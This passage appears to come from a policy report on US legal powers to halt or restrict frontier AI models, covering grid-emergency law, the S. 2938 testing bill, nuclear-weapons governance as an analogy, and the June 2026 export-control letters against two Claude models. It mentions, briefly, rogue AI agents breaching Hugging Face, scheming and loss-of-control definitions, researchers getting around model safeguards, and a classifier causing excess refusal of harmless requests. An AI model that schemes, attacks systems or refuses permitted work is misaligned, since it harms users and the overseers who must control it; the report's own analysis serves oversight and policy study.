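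Section 202(c) almost certainly does not let the energy secretary cut off power to a data centre on the grounds that the model inside it is dangerous. The statute authorises orders to supply electricity, and the emergency has to concern the power system. An aggressive lawyer might argue that the phrase "other causes" covers a dangerous model, but a court would probably limit it to causes like the shortages listed before it. The major questions doctrine would also count against such a broad reading of the secretary's power. The secretary might have a better case if a real shortage forced a choice between supplying a data centre and supplying a hospital, but the order would have to end when the shortage did.

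Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, covers attacks on the grid. The President must first declare a grid security emergency in writing. A cyberattack qualifies if it disrupts, or is about to disrupt, systems essential to the grid's reliability. The secretary may then order the owners, operators and users of the grid's most important parts to take whatever emergency measures are needed to protect or restore those parts. An order lasts up to fifteen days, and the President can extend the emergency for further periods of the same length.

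The word "users" makes section 215A a better fit for AI. Suppose that AI agents were attacking the grid from an American data centre powered by a major transmission line. The secretary might order the data centre's operator to disconnect it, on the theory that the operator was a user and the disconnection would protect the grid. This reading is also speculative. It depends on an attack that is under way or imminent, so it would not cover a training run that officials only feared might produce a dangerous model.

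Cutting the power would also be a crude way to stop training. Data centres often have generators or batteries, and some have their own power plants. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so a power cut would destroy only the work done since the last copy. The company could then resume training at another site, because the order would apply only to the original site and leave the saved weights intact.

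### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing programme inside the energy department and require developers to take part. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, they promised "real transparency" about risks to national security, civil liberties and workers.

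The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as the lapsed reporting requirement of 2023. 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 96 days to reach it. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution approving it. This keeps the department from extending its own jurisdiction, but if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models until Congress acted.

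Every developer above the threshold would have to join the programme and, on request, give the department whatever it needed to run the programme. That could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training. Developers mainly had to submit reports under the 2023 requirement, whereas this bill would let the government obtain the model itself.

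The department would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as a sophisticated attacker, and would bring in independent assessors where feasible. It would use the tests to estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". This term covers an enemy using the model as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and scheming, which the bill defines as behaviour that deceives the humans in charge. It also covers significant damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market.

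Some of these definitions are broad. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that answered in English when a user asked for French. The department would have to decide which failures deserved its attention.

#### What the bill could stop

No one could deploy a covered model without complying with the duties to take part and hand over materials. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to the model outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. A company that violated those duties or the deployment ban would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which a company with a very profitable model might choose to pay, though the bill sets no upper limit. The bill also doesn't name an official to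 impose the fine or set out a procedure for contesting it.

The bill's bar on deployment makes companies submit to testing, but it does not let the department block the release of a model that does badly. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that handed over everything could learn that its model helped to design biological weapons and still lawfully release it.

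A determined secretary might still find room for delay. The bill does not define "participate", and it sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests. The secretary could insist that a developer had not fully participated until testing was over, or keep asking for more material. The developer would reply that Congress required it to cooperate but not to wait for approval. A court would probably have to decide.

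The bill would let the department gather information during training, but not order a company to pause a run. A company counts as a developer if it takes "steps to initiate a training run" of a covered system, so the department could ask for the weights of a half-trained model and seek a fine if the company refused. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, though. The bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a developer might argue that no such system exists until the run has passed that point.

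The bar on deployment does not cover internal use, because a model that only its maker uses never leaves the maker's custody. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July began in an internal test, so the bar would not have prevented their use. An active testing programme might have warned officials what the agents could do.

#### Dates and the question of nationalisation

The department would have 90 days after enactment to start the programme. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The plan would cover licensing, certification, automated monitoring of AI hardware, and a possible new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal would thus use testing to find out what kind of regulator the country needs, which might not be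 the energy department.

The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed humans at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The options could include nationalisation. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objected that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology", and that fewer people would develop more advanced AI if the government could take any product that was too good.

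That misreads the bill, which tells the department to propose options but doesn't let it seize a company or a model. Congress would need to pass another law to allow that. The worry about investment does have some merit, since a company might hesitate to give its model weights to officials who were drafting plans for a takeover.

### The bill in Congress

Earlier bills gave the department a smaller role. The Department of Energy AI Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in July 2024, would have funded AI research at the national laboratories and work on AI risks. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The Future of AI Innovation Act would use the laboratories as test sites, in a programme shared with the Commerce Department's standards institute and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets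 renewed*. The act's standards would be voluntary.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. The Hugging Face breach gave the sponsors a new argument, and in September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

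Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

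The committee that received the bill may be another obstacle. In September its chairman, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different law with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, so its members, by backing S. 2938, would be giving a large new programme to the Energy Department, which other committees supervise.

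A House bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would send new models to the NSA for review, rather than the energy department, and have Commerce write the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. On this point, which matters most, the bill is stricter than S. 2938.

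### Objections to the energy department

The first objection is that the department would be testing an industry it wants to see grow. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and put the energy department in charge. The programme's purpose, according to the department's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, is to ensure that the United States "leads in AI-enabled scientific discovery". OpenAI signed an agreement to work with the department and sent an executive to a White House event for the programme.

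The department also works with chip makers on new supercomputers and has offered its own land for private AI data centres. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department chose a project called Prometheus to receive $60 million over three years. The Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, which has more than twenty industry partners and applies AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear reactors. An official who found a serious flaw in a partner's model might have to recommend measures that would delay the department's own projects. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and in 1974 separated its regulation from its promotion.

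Supporters can reply that people who build and run large AI systems are better able to test them. Other departments also have conflicts of interest, since the defence department buys AI and Commerce promotes exports. S. 2938 also limits what a biased official could do, because the energy department would only test and advise, but a biased tester could still do harm by choosing easy tests. Independent assessors would help, though the bill requires them only "to the extent feasible".

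Critics also doubt that a department of laboratories and reactors can regulate a product used by millions of people. The department does set energy-efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators, and it can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a model that fails. But that system works because the department can measure a refrigerator's electricity use by an agreed method and compare it with a legal limit. No comparable limit exists for scheming or loss of control, and S. 2938 would have the department find out what one might be.

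The third doubt is whether the department has the right expertise. Its clearest advantage is in nuclear weapons, but the incidents of 2026 involved hacking. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June executive order, does not name the energy secretary. It has the director of the NSA decide which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that meet a classified threshold for cyber capability. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, is the industry's main point of contact and had completed more than forty evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, its parent institute.

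The laboratories have expertise beyond warheads, however. The department helped to start the Human Genome Project, and in July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how AI models might help people with laboratory biology. The department also has a testbed called Mjölnir, which attacks AI models and compares how easily attackers can manipulate them or make them leak information. It is meant mainly for electricity companies and their suppliers. Energy staff already take part in the CAISI-led group of agencies that tests models, so the government can use the laboratories' knowledge without giving the department the lead.

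S. 2938 could create a security risk by bringing the weights of every leading American model into one department, which would become an obvious target for foreign spies. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that closer ties between AI companies and the national laboratories could strengthen defence research but also have important implications for national security. The department has long experience of protecting secrets, but in July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter some of its systems, including the NNSA's. The department said the effect was minimal. It could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, but its staff would then depend on the companies to show them the right model.

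## How defence and energy have divided nuclear weapons, and what carries over to AI

The US defence and energy departments share responsibility for nuclear weapons. Since 1946, American law has put civilians in charge of making them, while the armed forces prepare to use them. Congress and presidents have changed this division several times, usually after a dispute over who could be trusted.

### The bills of 1945 and 1946

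At the end of the Second World War, the Army ran the whole American nuclear programme, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. The first bill for peacetime, the May-Johnson bill, would have created a commission with sweeping powers, on which serving officers could sit. The Army had helped to draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman urged Congress on 3 October 1945 to pass it quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Groves testified in its favour with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science, and that they argued only government control could prevent misuse.

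Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi thought the May-Johnson bill acceptable, but many other Manhattan Project scientists did not. They had resented Groves's secrecy rules and wanted to exchange ideas freely. Opponents got the hearings moved to a new Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, and Truman quietly dropped the bill and later endorsed McMahon's, according to EBSCO.

McMahon at first wanted to shut the military out altogether. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to add a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. The House then voted to give the military one seat on the commission itself, but backed down when senators insisted on an all-civilian body, Time reported. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

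The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians, and gave it control of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can power a bomb) and the plants that made it. A Military Liaison Committee told the commission what the armed forces wanted but had no vote. The Act and the rival bill both assumed a government monopoly, so Congress debated only which part of the government would hold it.

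### Who kept the bombs

The Act did not specify who could order a nuclear attack, but it left finished weapons with the commission unless the President directed otherwise. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that this custody rule gave the President control over the bomb's use, because the armed forces could not get one without his approval.

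The military asked for the weapons many times, and Truman mostly refused. In July 1948 he told the commission's chairman that the bomb was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He gave way in stages, and in August 1950 some non-nuclear bomb parts went to bases in Britain, according to a White House memorandum of 1961 (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). From 1951 the military held nine complete weapons on Guam, the most Truman ever allowed. In September 1952 he approved rules that gave the defence department custody of all weapons abroad and as many at home as it needed to be ready. The President kept the power to decide whether to use them.

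Eisenhower transferred many more weapons to the military, which by January 1961 held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000. One reason was fear of a sudden Soviet attack. Another was that newer bombs had their nuclear cores sealed inside, so a civilian agency could no longer keep the core and hand over the rest.

Congress had made civilian custody the legal default but let the President change it by order, so it lasted only as long as presidents wanted it to.

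### Two reorganisations

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the industry and to license its reactors, checking that they were safe. By the early 1970s few people outside the commission trusted it to do both. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission had not properly considered environmental harm when it licensed reactors. In hearings that began the next year, some of the commission's own experts questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused its managers of playing down those doubts.

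The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. It gave licensing and inspection to an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research to a new agency that the energy department absorbed in 1977. The conflict of interest was one reason for the change. Another was that the oil embargo of 1973 had made politicians want one agency for research into every kind of energy.

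The weapons laboratories moved to the research agency, so the new regulator did not license their work on warheads. In 1988 Congress created a separate safety board for the weapons sites, but the board can only make recommendations to the energy secretary.

The second reorganisation followed a spying scare. In 1999 a House committee reported that China had stolen secrets about American warheads, and Los Alamos dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee, who had copied weapons files onto tapes. A presidential advisory panel concluded that the energy department could not reform itself. Congress responded by creating the NNSA, which opened in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside the department. Its administrator answers to the energy secretary, but other department officials cannot give its staff orders.

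The reform clarified who was responsible for security, but it did not ensure good security. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of an NNSA site in Tennessee and reached the building that stores weapons uranium. Congress had also acted before the facts were settled, and prosecutors later dropped 58 of the 59 charges against Lee.

### The division today

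The defence department now decides what kinds of warhead it needs, and builds and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. The NNSA designs, produces and maintains the warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*. The Nuclear Weapons Council coordinates the work of the two.

The council began as a compromise over who should pay for warheads. In 1984 most members of the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the defence department to pay, so that it would consider the cost of warheads when it asked for them. Other senators feared that this would weaken civilian control, and the secretaries of defence and energy both opposed it. A presidential task group then found that no senior body represented both departments, since the old liaison committee belonged only to the military and had lost much of its standing. Congress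 created the council on the group's advice, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Council*.

Five of the council's six members come from the defence department and one, the head of the NNSA, from energy. An under secretary of defence normally chairs it, but the NNSA's head does so when a majority of the council decides that a matter mainly concerns the energy department, according to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council*. The council approves the NNSA's budget proposals each year. If it judges a request too small for the military's needs, it must tell the energy secretary in writing what would be enough. A member who disagrees with one of its budget assessments must explain why in writing to the defence committees of Congress.

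In December 2025 Congress strengthened the council, which now evaluates questions of safety, security and control and approves any changes. Previously it only considered those questions. The NNSA still writes the yearly plan for the stockpile, in consultation with the defence secretary. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan*, the NNSA sends Congress a detailed version every second year, and the council then has 180 days to report on whether the plan is adequate.

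Even this long-established partnership has had trouble with routine coordination. In 2015 GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the two departments update a 1997 agreement and require their budget officials to attend all meetings of the council's support committees.

### Two judgements on each warhead

In 1995, President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the warheads because the government no longer tested them by exploding them. Congress later made the assessment a legal requirement, according to GAO.

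The US Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires the heads of the three weapons laboratories to each assess the warheads they are responsible for. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would carry out a nuclear attack, makes a separate assessment. All four must decide whether any problem requires a new underground test and report anything that made an accurate judgement difficult.

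A laboratory has a reason to defend a warhead it designed, so each laboratory head must appoint a red team, with experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The laboratory's report must summarise the red team's findings.

The reports are due by 1 December. The two secretaries may add comments, but they must pass every report to the President "without change" by 1 February. The President must send them to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defence committees by the end of March. A secretary can therefore dispute a finding but can't lawfully withhold or change it. The public cannot check how often the assessors disagree, because the reports are classified.

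### Nuclear emergencies

In August 1980 extortionists left a large bomb in a casino near Lake Tahoe and demanded $3 million. Bomb technicians from the FBI and the military responded, along with specialists from the energy department's Nuclear Emergency Search Team, as it was then called (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). The bomb contained only conventional explosives. It went off while the technicians were trying to disable it, but they had evacuated the building and nobody was hurt.

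The team, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, dates from 1974, when the government wanted scientists who could help the FBI look for a stolen or home-made nuclear device. The FBI leads the response to suspected terrorism inside the country. FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) says that federal agencies must treat any possible terrorist incident as a real one until the attorney general, acting through the FBI's director, decides otherwise. Agencies therefore don't have to settle who is in charge during a possible nuclear emergency.

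The energy department's specialists advise on what a device is and how to deal with it, and help trace where nuclear material came from. The NNSA also takes custody of damaged American weapons. The military guards its own weapons and can lend bomb technicians.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), issued in August, sets new rules for the team. The team's director may depart from the department's rules when lives or vital national interests require an immediate decision, but must record the reasons within 24 hours. During an operation involving a nuclear device, weapons material or classified parts, the senior energy official with custody of the material may also close off land that the federal government does not own.

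The agencies also get regular practice working together. The team works with law enforcement at events such as the Super Bowl. The Department of Energy reported in September that the team covered many more events than usual in summer 2026.

### Where the analogy fails

The federal government owned the bomb from the beginning, so when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, it moved a state programme from military to civilian control. Frontier AI belongs to private companies, which Hastings-Woodhouse notes is a difference from earlier strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons and space exploration. A government that wanted to copy the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would first have to take over a private industry.

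Warheads also have one customer and one purpose. The same AI model may write software for a bank, tutor a child and help a chemist, so a stop order could disrupt the work of millions of people who have done nothing dangerous. Civilians use nuclear power too, but they buy the electricity without ever handling the reactor.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, so inspectors who find that amount missing know that something is wrong. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing, and every copy works as well as the original.

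In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that AI also has a physical bottleneck, the advanced chips used for training. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. By this measure, AI would be easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed for training, or if developers could spread a training run across many sites.

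His argument is convincing for training but weaker for the use of a model after training. Chips are more like the plant that enriches uranium than the uranium itself. A government that controls chips can limit who trains a frontier model, but running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so a thief could use stolen weights on a much smaller set of machines.

A model's danger is also harder to measure than a warhead's. Belfield notes that governments set thresholds by computing power because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. People who assess a warhead know what it is supposed to do and can compare it with records of more than a thousand American test explosions.

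### What carries over

The annual assessment of warheads offers the strongest lesson for AI, because it concerns officials' incentives rather than plutonium. Congress could require the directors of the national laboratories and the head of the NSA to report separately on a model's dangers, with red teams from other institutions, and could forbid their superiors from editing the reports. It could also require each tester to disclose what the developer refused to show. These reports would be less reliable than those on warheads until the science of testing AI improved.

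The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress split up in 1974, had expertise, but the public stopped believing its safety decisions because it also promoted the industry. The defence and energy departments have similar conflicts of interest over AI. Either could advise on danger, but an office that can order work to stop would need more independence than the NNSA, whose head still answers to the energy secretary.

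Civilian custody carries over to AI only partly. A rule that kept a dangerous model's weights in a secure civilian facility might work before release, if nobody had already copied them. The history of the 1950s suggests that the armed forces would soon ask for their own copy, and that a President could grant it unless Congress had forbidden it.

The Nuclear Weapons Council is a poor model for making urgent decisions. It has to meet only once every three months, it tries to reach consensus, and the defence department, which uses the weapons, has most of the seats. It would suit slower work, such as agreeing on which tests matter. The emergency rules are a better model for the first hours of a crisis because they name a lead agency in advance and let an expert act first and justify the decision the next day.

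### The two departments compared

| Criterion | Defence department | Energy department |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Strong on hacking, foreign spying and protecting secret networks | Strong on nuclear weapons science, with classified supercomputers and experience of testing AI models |
| Legal power | Can set contract terms, exclude suppliers and place priority orders, but cannot halt private training | Can protect nuclear weapons data and ask the attorney general to seek an injunction, but probably cannot halt private training |
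| Speed | Can cut off a supplier within days, though haste has already cost it one court case | Can give expert advice quickly, but thorough testing takes months and an injunction needs a judge |
| Freedom from conflicting aims | Weak, because it buys frontier models and has objected to safeguards on them | Weak, because it promotes AI for science and works with the companies it would test |
| Accountability | Courts can review its decisions, usually after they take effect, and secrecy may hide the evidence | A court must approve an injunction first, but outsiders cannot check classified tests |

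The energy department is better placed than the defence department to judge whether an AI model can explain how to build a nuclear bomb, but less well placed to find out whether a foreign government has stolen the model.

### An invented case

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model and finds that it corrects mistakes in a warhead design and explains the corrections. The same evening, the company's security staff notice that someone has copied a large amount of data from the servers that hold the model's weights. The company sells to both departments, trained the model without any government data, and wants to cooperate. It calls the FBI, the NNSA and the NSA.

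#### The first day

The company's testers have no clearance, so they cannot tell whether the model's answers are right. The NNSA's weapons scientists can read the transcripts and give a first opinion. The energy department can also warn the company that the answers contain Restricted Data and ask it to store them securely, but it cannot order the company to switch the model off.

The emergency team could send advisers if the company agreed. Its power to close off land would almost certainly not apply, because servers are neither nuclear devices nor weapons material, and the department would not have custody of them. The team's radiation detectors could not help find a copied file.

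The NSA can help the company secure its network and can search foreign intelligence for signs of the stolen copy. The defence department can suspend its use of the company's products under its contracts, but it cannot send soldiers to seize the servers. The FBI would investigate the theft and could ask a judge for a search warrant.

#### The first week

With the company's permission, the NNSA could move the model to a classified computer and compare its answers with real designs. If the tests confirmed the danger, the energy secretary could ask the attorney general to seek an injunction against releasing the model. A judge can grant a temporary order quickly, as one did in the 1979 case against *The Progressive*.

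The government would have a stronger case against this model than against an ordinary training run, because it could show that the model produces nuclear secrets. It might ask the judge to stop uncleared employees from questioning the model about weapons, or from using it at all, which would come close to halting internal use. No court has considered either request, and the company could reply that filtering nuclear questions would be enough.

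The defence department could try to exclude the company from its contracts under FASCSA, a purchasing law that allows action without notice in urgent cases. It might argue that whoever holds the stolen weights could study them for weaknesses in related models that the military uses. Excluding a company that had reported its own problem would be strange, and it might discourage other developers from reporting theirs. If the stolen copy was found on a server abroad, Cyber Command could seek authorisation to disable it.

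#### The first month

The energy department could help the attorney general argue for a longer injunction and help the company build a filter, as it did for Claude. If the company stopped cooperating, the department could try to subpoena documents under the Atomic Energy Act, though no court has decided whether that subpoena power covers an AI model. The defence department could complete a formal supply-chain designation, this time with a proper risk assessment, and warn other developers how the thieves got in.

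The company might keep using the model for its own research behind a filter, or start training a more capable successor. Neither department could stop it unless a judge had accepted the broadest reading of the Atomic Energy Act. Even an injunction against the company would not affect the stolen copy, which would be held by someone who had already broken the law.

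## How the Commerce Department took two AI models offline in June 2026

Neither the defence department nor the energy department can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved nearly the same result with a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within five hours. This was the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

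### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in software.

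Security officials were already uneasy about Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about fifty more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

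The immediate trigger was a finding by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards and obtained information that could help an attacker, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

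Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Axios also quoted a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

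The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times (2026), until further notice Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model or make it available to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

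Lutnick signed the order, but he may not have been the main decision-maker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the President, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former White House AI czar David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. The Commerce Department's own AI testers at CAISI were only peripherally involved. This makes accountability harder, because Congress and the courts would normally question the official who signed the order.

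### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

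On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks in its models and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

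The company had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but which also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government's own researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for their research. No statute required any of this, but Lutnick had a strong bargaining position because Anthropic could not sell its best models until he was satisfied. By September he was saying "We trust Anthropic", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

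### The rules behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can add an item to a public control list, which normally involves publishing a rule. It can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. That requirement takes effect immediately.

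Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Those letters often came before broader, public restrictions. The June letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation at 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries such as China and Russia.

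Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that worry concerns a short list of countries, such as Russia, and the letter also required Anthropic to have a licence to serve ordinary users in countries like Canada.

The rule on deemed exports extended the order to people inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code in the United States to a foreign person, meaning someone who is not a citizen or permanent resident, counts as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore also applied to many of Anthropic's engineers.

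### Does using a model count as an export?

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the clearest candidate is a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users get answers to their questions, not the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. According to Mayer Brown, BIS took the same approach to remotely used software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies have widely relied on them.

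In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of copying Claude's abilities this way. The government could argue that if enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access to the model amounts to a release of its technology.

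The essay in Harvard Law Review answers this argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that humans mostly cannot read. An engineer can recover source code from object code with a lot of effort. Yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so the possibility of extracting a technology has not been enough alone to trigger the rule. Distillation also requires very heavy use of a model. It might justify limits on accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but it does little to justify banning a single foreign employee of an American firm.

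Another theory treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking software might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and it named no controlled item that the answers would help build. Even under this theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Fable's filters were failing, which Anthropic denied.

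Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, but it has a weakness because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable without publishing the software.

Experts disagreed about how a court would rule. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before the letter became public, thought the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He thought it might also violate the First Amendment. Based on the available arguments, the Commerce Department could probably have restricted foreign access to the weights but would have struggled to defend a ban on ordinary foreign users.

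A more orderly option was for BIS to publish technical criteria for dangerous models and place them in a temporary category of its control list. Mayer Brown suggests this would give every developer the same warning. The Biden administration tried something similar in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which put controls on model weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation.

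### The sanctions law as an alternative

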